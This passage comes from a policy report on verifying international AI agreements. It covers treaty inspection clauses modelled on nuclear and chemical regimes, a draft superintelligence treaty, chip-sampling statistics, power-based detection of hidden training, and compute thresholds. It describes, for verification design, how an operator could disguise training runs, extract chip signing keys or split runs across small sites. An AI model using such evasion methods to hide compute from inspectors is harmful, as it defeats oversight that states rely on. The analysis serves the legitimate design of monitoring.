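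Inspectors also may not give orders to staff or operate equipment themselves. They have to ask the operator to run it for them. In a data centre, the company's own engineer would type the commands that retrieve the activity records, so an inspector would need some independent way to tell whether the records were genuine.

The nuclear agreement is weakest on undeclared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can request a "special inspection" when it finds a state's information inadequate, but it needs the state's agreement to visit extra locations. The agency's board can call on the state to act urgently, as it did with North Korea in 1993, but North Korea refused. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, governments set out to widen the agency's powers. The IAEA explains that it lacked the legal authority for some of the new measures, so a committee met 55 times in 1996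 and 1997 to negotiate the Additional Protocol, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

States under the protocol declare much more, including their nuclear plans for the next ten years and their exports of reactor and enrichment equipment (Congressional Research Service, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site. They also have "complementary access" to look for undeclared material and resolve inconsistencies in a state's declarations (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, 2021). They usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting.

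Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain resisted a strong protocol because it would not bind the United States, which already had nuclear weapons. President Clinton ended the deadlock by promising to apply the new measures in the United States as fully as possible, consistent with its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The leading AI states would probably have to make a similar promise before others opened their data centres to inspectors.

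*Verification methods for international AI agreements* classifies inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers as needing the host state's approval. Under a good mandate, each state gives this approval once, when it joins, so that a government suspected of a violation cannot withhold it later.

### Challenge inspections

The chemical convention has the strongest inspection right of the major multilateral treaties. Any member may request an inspection of "any facility or location" in another member's territory to resolve a question about compliance, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The procedure runs as follows:

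1. The accusing state names the site and explains its concern.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31 votes, and the request must be frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.
3. The director-general sends inspectors from a special list, giving the host at least 12 hours' notice of their arrival.
4. The host and the team settle the boundary of the site. The host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.
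5. The team inspects for up to 84 hours and reports to the council.

The voting rule is important because an inspection request goes ahead unless a large majority votes to block it. The accused state and a few allies therefore cannot stop it.

No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although members have accused one another of violations. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in Syria in 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. States have reasons to hold back. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused can present the result as proof of innocence and may then demand an inspection in return. Some officials and analysts have warned that the right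 to request these inspections will lose its power to deter if no one uses it. It may have deterred violations even without being used, but there is no way to tell from the record.

The 108-hour delay would be a serious problem for AI because an operator could delete a training run's records in far less time. A challenge clause for data centres would therefore need a separate duty to preserve evidence that begins when the host receives notice.

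States may also want to limit the number of inspections, and they can disagree over the limit. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963 came down to the number of on-site inspections a year. Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three. They settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests and needed no inspectors.

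### Confidentiality and immunity

Managed access means that a host may shield unrelated secrets as long as inspectors can still answer their question. The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex suggests measures such as removing sensitive papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, and letting inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of entering all of them. Logging off computers is a sensible precaution in a chemical plant, but in a data centre it would hide most of the evidence. An AI treaty would therefore have to list the records that a host may never shield, such as the number of chips on the site and the hours they ran.

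Some states settle these matters in advance. When the US government submitted its Additional Protocol to the Senate in 2002, it attached a side arrangement listing some of the measures it would use to protect sensitive information (*U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, 2002).

INFCIRC/153 forbids the agency from passing what it learns to any other state, organisation or person. Inside the agency, only the board, and staff who need the information for their work, may see it. The AI equivalent would also have to cover what inspectors remember, since a specialist who reads a company's training code could later work for a competitor.

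Inspectors need immunity as well, or a host could arrest or sue them for what they report. INFCIRC/153 requires states to grant the immunities the agency's staff need to do their jobs. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have much the same personal protection as diplomats, and the host may not search their papers. This would alarm an AI company, because an inspector could carry out valuable code on a storage device the size of a fingernail. The treaty could keep the inspectors' personal immunity but require them to use only equipment that stays on the site.

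A host also has some say over which inspectors it admits. Under INFCIRC/153, a state has 30 days to accept or reject each proposed inspector, and repeated refusals go to the board. Under the chemical convention, members raise objections before any dispute arises. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, only specially designated inspectors may carry out challenge inspections. Once a state has received notice of an inspection, it can no longer remove inspectors from the team.

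### Changing the rules, voting and withdrawal

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA's board a fast way to update its two technical lists, but the board had not used it once in the 25 years to 2022, according to Mayhew (2023), in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*. One list covers activities that states must declare, and the other covers equipment whose export they must report. The board may amend both on the advice of a working group of experts, and the changes then apply automatically to every state with a protocol.

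The lists needed updating. Mayhew describes a study that considered 38 technologies and presented 12 as case studies, including equipment for newer ways of reprocessing spent fuel. One entry on the lists defines reactor coolant pumps by an American engineering standard that has since changed, so states may report the wrong pumps.

Mayhew gives mostly political reasons why the update clause has gone unused. The board has to act first, and its members would want approval from their governments before accepting any recommendation. A later committee on strengthening safeguards, which met from 2005 to 2007, was hampered by politics from the start. Mayhew also warns that the longer the clause goes unused, the more political its first use will become.

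An AI treaty would need to revise its compute threshold far more often. The technical staff could propose a new threshold every six months, which would take effect unless two-thirds of the council objected. States would reasonably say this gives the staff too much discretion, so the treaty might forbid any single revision from changing the threshold by more than a factor of three.

Voting rules should depend on the type of decision. The IAEA's 35-member board takes most decisions by simple majority, while the OPCW's council needs two-thirds for matters of substance. A high threshold makes sense for amending the treaty or punishing a member, but requiring one to start an inspection mainly protects the accused member.

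The final clause concerns withdrawal. A state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, and the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Under INFCIRC/153, a state's safeguards agreement ends when it leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty. With 5,000 H100s, a state could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about two months, which is within a 90-day notice period. Inspections would have to continue throughout that period, and the treaty would have to specify what happens to the chips afterwards.

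### Why the biological treaty has no inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with none of these inspection clauses. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

In 1994 the members set up a group to negotiate a protocol that would create an organisation, an executive council and a technical secretariat. States would have declared certain laboratories and production sites and accepted visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' confidential information at risk. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed.

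The US pharmaceutical industry had lobbied over trade secrets, but the doubt about whether inspections would detect violations is harder to answer. A vaccine plant has legitimate reasons to own equipment that could grow a weapon, and staff can sterilise it before inspectors arrive. A data centre is similar in one respect, since its owner can change what the machines do within minutes. If an inspection would reveal little, even a small risk to trade secrets can seem unjustified. Unlike the pharmaceutical industry, the American chemical industry helped negotiators work out the chemical convention's inspection rules and supported ratification. AI negotiators would benefit from running trial inspections with companies before they write the text.

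Members of the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty, including its verification. The group had not agreed on a verification system by its original deadline, the end of 2025. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. This was a change from the US position in 2001, but the convention still has no inspectorate.

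### The draft superintelligence agreement

The most complete attempt at an AI mandate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues regard the numbers in the draft as best guesses.

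| Clause | Provision in the draft |
|---|---|
| Scope | Ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, approval for runs above 10²², and limits on some AI research |
| Declarations | Register of every cluster larger than 16 H100s within 120 days, with updates at least every 90 days |
| Routine access | Continuous on-site monitoring, with less physical access at sensitive sites |
| Challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours of the council's approval, at most 20 times a year in each country |
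| Confidentiality | Inspectors report only relevant information and take no data out of training facilities |
| Immunities | Apparently none |
| Technical changes | The director-general can change thresholds for 30 days in urgent cases, after which the council must approve |
| Voting | Consensus of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, and removal or destruction of large clusters and chipmaking equipment |

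The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The limit on unregistered clusters fits the ban fairly well, because 16 chips would need almost five years to perform 10²⁴ operations at the H100 speed used earlier. But they could perform 10²² in about 18 days, so a small unregistered cluster could pass the approval threshold without anyone noticing.

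The draft's technical body would have much more power than the IAEA. It could approve or refuse chip transfers, pause a training run, and require owners to switch off chips whose use it could not verify. Any run above 10²² operations would also need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either government could stop a medium-sized training run in any member state.

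The United States and China would control this body. They would appoint its head, fund it and hold a veto over its decisions, though they could add other states to the council. They could also amend the treaty between themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where AI power lies and lets the agreement adapt quickly. Governments in Europe, India or the Gulf would probably reject a treaty that two rivals could rewrite without their consent.

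The draft's most serious flaw is its rule for approving challenge inspections. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the voting rule, so that an inspection needs the council's consensus. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese data centre, China could block the inspection. Both powers would keep their own intelligence operations and receive all of the technical body's data, so the accuser could at least learn something from a refusal. But it would then have to choose between living with the suspicion and moving towards sanctions or force.

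The draft would allow members to sabotage or destroy AI facilities as a last resort, even in states that never joined. Many international lawyers would object that a training run is not an armed attack, which the UN Charter requires for self-defence, and that a treaty cannot remove the rights of states outside it. Scher and colleagues reply that spelling out the threat of force strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty set limits on it.

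Many researchers would object most to the limits on research. Scher and colleagues say they dislike these limits too, but defend them on the grounds that better methods keep reducing the compute a given capability needs. If that requirement falls threefold each year, the rate they cite, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would in four years take close to 10²², the draft's approval threshold. They also acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

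### From the treaty to the data-centre door

A treaty binds governments, but a company usually owns the data centre. Before inspectors can enter, national law must require the company to admit them and must give officials a lawful way to act if the company refuses.

Australia's chemical weapons act shows what a legal mandate for inspection can cover. The version from the Australian Government (2014) provides for warrants, including by telephone, as well as challenge inspections, managed access and agreements for individual facilities. It also makes interfering with monitoring equipment an offence. Inspectors need practical support too. Under a guide from NACWC, Indian escort officers arrange customs and immigration clearance, transport and accommodation for the visiting team.

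The United States presents harder problems. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that American courts can enforce a treaty as domestic law only if its terms show that it was meant to have this effect or Congress passes a statute to implement it. Congress passed one for the chemical convention in 1998, and federal rules now explain the challenge inspection procedure to companies (the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clarification procedures; challenge inspection requests pursuant to Article IX of the Convention*).

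A statute must still respect the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that safety inspectors generally need a warrant when a business refuses to admit them. For a routine visit, a judge can issue an administrative warrant if the site is due for inspection under a neutral plan. A few heavily regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, have less protection, but the Court has kept that list short, and it does not include data centres.

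Challenge inspections are more difficult because they rest on suspicion. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required officials to obtain a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, if an owner refuses a challenge inspection. In an AI case, the evidence might come from Chinese intelligence, and Beijing might not want an American judge to see it. The convention lets a host country take account of its constitutional duties on searches and property. An AI treaty would probably need similar wording, although every other member could then cite its own constitution to limit inspections.

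The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to compensate owners if it takes their secrets by disclosing them. Inspectors are hard to sue because they have immunity, so the 1998 statute lets owners claim compensation from the US government when an inspector's actions take their property. A leaked training method could be worth billions of dollars, and Congress might hesitate to accept that liability.

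The same statute allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception. If Congress added one to an AI law, other legislatures could copy it, and the inspection right would then be weakest at military data centres.

### A model clause

A treaty among several states, with the 10²⁵-operation licensing rule used earlier, could state its challenge right like this:

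> Any Party with credible evidence of an unlicensed training run may request an inspection of any site in another Party's territory. The inspection shall proceed unless three-quarters of the Council, excluding the two Parties concerned, vote within 12 hours to stop it. The host shall preserve all relevant records from the time of notice and admit inspectors within 24 hours. The host may shield unrelated information but shall answer the inspectors' question by other means.

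Requiring "credible evidence" discourages the use of inspections to look for secrets, but the accused will say that the evidence is not credible, and the accuser may not want to show all of it. The council could let a small panel examine intelligence in private, if the members trusted the panel.

The phrase "an unlicensed training run" may be too narrow for an inspection mandate, because a satellite image can reveal an undeclared building full of chips but not what they are computing. Adding "or an undeclared cluster" would solve this problem and bring many more sites under the mandate.

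"Any site" includes military bases and intelligence agencies, and the major powers would contest this phrase more than any other. If the mandate exempted these sites, a government could cheat by putting its chips there.

Under the "unless three-quarters" rule, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the voting members vote to stop it. The rule is meant to deny the accused state a veto, but Washington and Beijing might reject it for that reason. In a treaty between only those two, excluding both parties from the vote would leave nobody to vote, so each would need an automatic right to inspect the other, with an annual limit on inspections.

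A requirement to "preserve all relevant records" would be hard to meet because large clusters produce huge volumes of data and routinely overwrite it. Companies would want a short list of records to keep and payment for storing them.

A requirement to grant access "within 24 hours" may not leave an American court enough time to act, and it certainly gives a dishonest operator time to delete files. Having a judge on call could help the court act in time. Dealing with deletion requires recording equipment that the operator does not control.

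Allowing a host to answer inspectors' concerns "by other means" protects legitimate secrets, but the parties could argue endlessly over whether the host has answered. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar wording, but no state has used its challenge inspection procedure, so inspectors have no precedent for how much a host must show.

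## Declaring, monitoring and inspecting data centres

Most of an inspectorate's work would be routine, unlike a challenge inspection, which follows a suspicion. Baker and colleagues split the routine work into checking whether the computing that a state declares follows the rules and checking whether the state does any large-scale computing that it hasn't declared. Inspectors would have to repeat both checks in a cycle, because companies install new chips and start new training runs all the time.

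| Step | Who does it | What works with existing hardware | What needs new devices or research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare sites, chips and planned runs | Companies report to a national authority, which reports to the inspectorate | Serial-number lists and billing records | Chips that report their own location reliably |
| Compare declarations with outside data | The inspectorate's analysts, with help from national intelligence services | Satellite images, power and customs data | Ways to find small undeclared sites |
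| Count and seal chips | Field inspectors | Random checks, cameras and seals | Tamper-proof enclosures for servers |
| Watch workloads | Engineers who install and read instruments | Power meters and counters already on the chips, against a cooperative operator | Network taps and on-chip meters that both sides trust |
| Confirm model evaluations | Specialists in testing models | Tests at the developer's site | Secure tests of models that run on many chips |

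### What states declare

A useful declaration would give each site's address, power supply and network layout, the serial number of every chip, and the training runs that the operator plans. Much of this information exists already. Cloud companies record chip types, chip-hours and power draw to bill customers and run their services. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates these records as usable today, but they don't cover companies that use their own data centres, and no single provider can see a customer's work elsewhere.

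Larsen and Dean propose that each AI company keep a database of all the compute it uses. Every entry would list the chip-hours, the type of chip, the kind of work and the model. They argue that these logs would need further auditing to be robust enough to verify a slowdown, and that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

An error of 6% is small enough to confirm that a company has moved most of its compute away from making models more capable, but too large to rule out a single forbidden run. For a company with 300,000 H100s, 6% is 18,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in 16 days.

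Existing laws give inspectors little to build on. Ansari reviewed the EU's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary scheme, and found that all three relied on companies' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

### Comparing declarations with outside data

Analysts can check a declaration against power records before inspectors visit the site. Suppose each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. A site that declares 50,000 chips should then draw up to 70 megawatts. If the grid operator's records show 134 megawatts, the site has either another large load or about 46,000 undeclared chips.

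Satellites can show a data centre's building, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared images can reveal its heat. Customs records show chips entering a country, though tracing smuggled chips is a job for export-control agencies. National intelligence services can contribute their own information, and employees may report a site that their government has concealed.

Evidence from each source can have an innocent explanation. Ansari points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Researchers have begun to study how to detect undeclared computing from the grid's side, for instance in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026). Large sites are the easiest to find. On the same assumption, 96,000 chips draw 134 megawatts, while 2,700 chips draw under 4 megawatts, as many factories do.

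### Counting and sealing chips

To check whether chips have left a site, inspectors have to draw serial numbers at random from the declared list and ask to see each chip. If they picked machines from the racks instead, they would only check chips that are still there.

They don't need to see them all. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing, each draw has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that *n* draws all do so is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, this must fall to 5%, which gives:

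*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*)

Inspectors must check 299 chips if 1% are missing, and 2,995 if 0.1% are missing. At five minutes a chip, the first sample takes 25 hours of work and the second about 250.

The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the site. In a data centre with only 5,000 chips, of which 50 are missing, inspectors need to sample about 290. But the formula assumes that the host cannot predict the sample or move chips between sites during the check, and that inspectors recognise every substitute. If they recognise only 80% of substitutes, the sample needed when 1% of chips are missing rises from 299 to 373.

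Negotiators must also decide what percentage loss inspections should be able to detect. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1% is 1,000 chips, which would need 290 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. In a country with 5 million chips, 1% is 50,000, which could do the same work in six days. Inspectors should therefore sample from the whole national list and set the sample size by the number of missing chips that would be dangerous. To detect a loss of 1,000 chips from 5 million, they would need to check about 15,000. They would also have to be willing to visit any listed site, since a state could take all the missing chips from sites that inspectors never visit.

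After the count, inspectors can seal server cabinets and install cameras, so the next team only has to check the seals, the recordings and any new equipment. A seal shows whether someone has opened a cabinet but does not keep anyone out. Ansari argues that AI verification should aim to detect tampering rather than prevent it, as the IAEA does, because no device will keep out a determined state indefinitely.

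Chips might eventually help to confirm their own location. A chip would answer coded messages from servers at known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay would limit how far the chip could be from each server. Ansari considers a software version feasible in the near term and cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. Scher and Thiergart identify the main weakness as the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

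### How often inspectors must visit

The interval between visits depends on how quickly a site could complete a forbidden run. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the H100 figure used earlier, and runs continuously, it completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 96,000 chips for 30 days.

| Chips used | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
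|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 58 days | 579 days |
| 16,000 | 18 days | 181 days |
| 96,000 | 3 days | 30 days |
| 300,000 | 23 hours | 10 days |

If inspectors can see only what the chips are doing during a visit, at least one visit must fall within a training run to detect it. A site with 96,000 chips would take 30 days to reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations, so visits must be less than 30 days apart. If inspectors and governments need ten days to report, decide and act, visits must be less than 20 days apart to stop the run before it reaches the limit.

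An operator who knows the inspection timetable also knows when to behave well. If inspectors instead arrive unannounced at random times, an average of *g* days apart, the chance that no visit falls within a 30-day run is e^(−30/*g*). Reducing that chance to 5% requires a visit every ten days on average.

If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, the same site could reach it in three days, so random visits would have to average one a day. It would be simpler to station inspectors at the site, as the Americans did at Votkinsk. Scher and Thiergart warn that operators could also spread one run across several sites of about 5,000 chips each, so even fairly small data centres may need monitoring.

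Inspectors can visit less often if a sealed recorder preserves trustworthy evidence, returning every month or quarter to collect the data and check the equipment. However, they might then discover a violation only after the model was finished. For inspectors to learn of a violation in time to stop the training run, the recorder would have to send an alarm outside the building, and some governments would object to any permanent link from a sensitive site.

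### Accounting for every chip-hour

In compute accounting, an operator registers every job and inspectors verify a sample of the entries. The operator can then show that the unexplained chip-hours add up to less than a forbidden run would need.

Inspectors could verify an entry by rerunning part of the job on separate machines and comparing the results. Those machines would hold a company's code and data, so both sides would have to trust them not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues suggest building small clusters that both sides guard.

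Power meters could help inspectors deal with unexplained chip-hours. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation is consistent with a given record of power use. To enforce a compute threshold, inspectors wouldn't need to identify every job as long as the unexplained computation was too small for a run above the threshold.

Scher and Thiergart also favor limiting how fast data can enter and leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text to and from customers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when training a model together. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology. Ansari is less confident and rates chips with built-in limits as speculative, though limits on the size of clusters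 may be feasible soon. Ansari also notes that companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents.

### What existing hardware can do

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

- security features inside the chips, which would record what the chips do
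- network taps, which would intercept the data that chips exchange
- analogue sensors, such as power meters, placed outside the chips
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people can lie. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress. Inspectors could add some versions of the taps and sensors to chips already in use, which is a practical advantage over security features.

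Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy is more detailed. It rates 20 hardware methods for monitoring, verification and enforcement by the most advanced version described in the published literature. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating. Some methods appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready and a secure one is not.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
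| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Physical inspection, analysis of trade data, rough power monitoring |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | A register of chips, location checks by signal delay |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, with no working prototype | Counters that securely record a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |
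| Speculative | An idea with no clear route to a device | Training runs that start only after several governments approve them cryptographically |

The methods a treaty most needs are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. By then, more countries may be making advanced chips, which would make it harder to persuade every manufacturer to include the mechanisms.

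Other researchers are somewhat more hopeful. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in under two years and then attach it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues at Oxford think five years of serious effort could make rules on what data centres compute verifiable. These estimates contradict each other less than they appear to, because they concern different devices and levels of security. None of these devices would be ready in time for a treaty that took effect next year.

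*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, sensibly concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably require states to shut data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Better verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen. Verifying that 96,000 chips are switched off is much easier than verifying that they are serving customers and not training a model, but a shutdown would also stop all the legitimate work.

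### Reading workloads from power use

When Ansari wrote, no published study had measured how often power monitoring would mistake other work for training. Several teams reported error rates later in 2026.

Training leaves a pattern in a chip's power use. In each step, the chip runs data through the model, works backwards to calculate how the weights should change, and updates them. A chip used only to answer customers' questions skips the last two stages.

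In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings, taking 10 million measurements a second, while the chip trained or ran one of 17 openly available models or did one of 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference (running a model) and other computing. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

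They then made 680 more recordings in which the operator disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise in turn, after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training for three disguises, but only 48–88% for the hardest one. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power when a chip updates the weights raised detection of the hardest one to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69% in the reported examples.

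These results are good for a cheap sensor, but the experiment differed greatly from a real inspection. The largest model had 21 billion parameters and fitted on one chip, whereas developers spread a frontier run over thousands. The inference recordings showed models reading text but not generating it, and generating text is a large part of what a commercial service does. The evidence still comes from very few chips, since *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also used an H200.

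Inspectors could instead read the counters already built into Nvidia chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a method that reads nine of them every second, including temperature, memory use and power, without slowing the chip or exposing the model. Gargiulo and Kulp report that the method averaged 98.2% accuracy across twenty families of techniques for disguising training, but only 42.6% on the hardest case. The operator also controls the software that reports the counters and could send false readings. The counters are therefore more useful for domestic regulation of cooperative companies than for a treaty between rivals.

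The site in the timing example would need 96,000 probes to have one on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies the use of a single meter for a whole data centre. When thousands of chips train together, they all compute and then all exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The paper's program follows this rhythm even when it drifts, and needs only two meter readings a second.

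When the operator hid nothing, the program detected at least 96% of training in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day has 288 windows, so one site would produce about three false alarms daily. To reduce these, Kimpson and colleagues also combined the evidence from a whole day. The program then detected at least 87% of runs even against the strongest of eight disguises, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. At this rate, an inspectorate watching 200 sites would get one false alarm about every five days, which seems manageable.

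In small-scale tests, the strongest disguise also required 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model. A run that would take 5,000 chips 58 days would then take between 112 and 213 days, which gives inspectors more time.

However, Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data. Their simulated site devoted 90% of its AI computing power to one main job, and a secret run on a tenth of a busy site's chips would leave a much fainter signal. The program also detects the rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would set it off. Inspectors should treat an alarm as a reason to ask for records and visit the site, but a finding of violation would need stronger evidence.

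Power monitoring would help even less with rules on how companies use finished models. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates monitoring the power used by individual requests to a model as speculative and finds no company that offers it.

### Confirming evaluations

In the final step of the cycle, specialists confirm that the developer tested the right model and that neither side stole anything during the test.

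The developer could identify the model by computing a short digital fingerprint of its weights. Evaluators would compare the fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model running in the data centre. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so evaluators would have to repeat the comparison after every update.

Some Nvidia chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that could run only code both sides had approved. This would hide the test questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluators. Ansari reports that the H100's version did not yet work across several chips at once, as frontier models require, and that Nvidia planned to add this in a later generation. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. For now, evaluators would probably work in a guarded room at the developer's site, on machines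 that both sides had inspected.

Confidentiality can limit what outside evaluators report, as happened at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help competitors. METR had kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the removed material.

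Treaty evaluators would need at least that right. Member governments would probably also want to see the evidence in private, although some would have competing AI companies at home.

### How efficiency gains erode a compute threshold

The calculations so far treat 10²⁶ operations as a fixed amount of danger, but developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less compute. To measure this progress, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* gives each model a single capability score and each test a difficulty score, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. It estimated in December 2025 that the compute needed to reach a given capability score falls about sixfold a year.

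At that rate, a capability that now takes 96,000 chips running for 30 days would take about 16,000 chips running for the same time after one year, and 2,700 after two. Inspectors would have to look for a smaller loss of chips each year. The last column of the table applies the sampling formula to a country with 5 million chips.

| | Operations needed | Chips for a 30-day run | Chips to check for a 95% chance of noticing the loss |
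|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 96,000 | 155 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 935 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,700 | about 5,500 |

The inspection effort therefore also grows almost sixfold a year, even if the country buys no more chips. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would stop covering this capability after about 15 months, or after about 25 months if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues used for their draft treaty.

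To keep up with a sixfold annual gain, a treaty body would have to lower the threshold by a factor of about 2.4 every six months. The six-monthly revisions suggested earlier could change it by at most a factor of three, which would be just fast enough.

Progress may have sped up since then. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's published figures for the pretraining loss (prediction error) of 13 models. They found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so efficiency has not necessarily improved seven times faster, but the finding is a reason not to write a fixed sixfold rate into a treaty.

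Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which suggests that a limit at that level is already too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes the statement that many used "considerably less" and notes that the figures include the later rounds of training. backslashN worries that clusters too small to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. A commenter replies that the company's strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

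Both points seem right. A limit of 10²⁶ may still cover some of the most capable models, but a state could comply with it and remain close to the frontier. The state would also need good training methods to do this. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. But methods spread through publications, departing staff and theft.

Experts disagree on whether to raise or lower the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's figure from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because developers keep using more compute and a fixed figure covers more and more models. Anthropic recommends 10²⁵ because 10²⁶ misses capable models. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous models but gives regulators more work, so the choice depends partly on how many models an inspectorate can examine.

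### Using capability thresholds

A capability threshold avoids this problem because it applies to what a model can do, however little compute its developer used. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argues in the 凤凰网 report that regulation should consider models' abilities and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of training runs.

The main difficulty, as with licences, is that nobody can test a model before it exists, so the two kinds of threshold would work better together. Developers would have to declare any training run above a low compute threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations, and submit the model for testing during training. The test results would then determine whether the run could continue.

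Inspectors would also need a measure that developers could not easily manipulate. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, would base the common limits mentioned earlier partly on perplexity, a form of pretraining loss. Perplexity is a specific number that evaluators can compute before the later rounds of training. But OpenAI's published figures come from a test on its own software code, which other companies do not have. An inspectorate would need a secret collection of text for testing every company's models.

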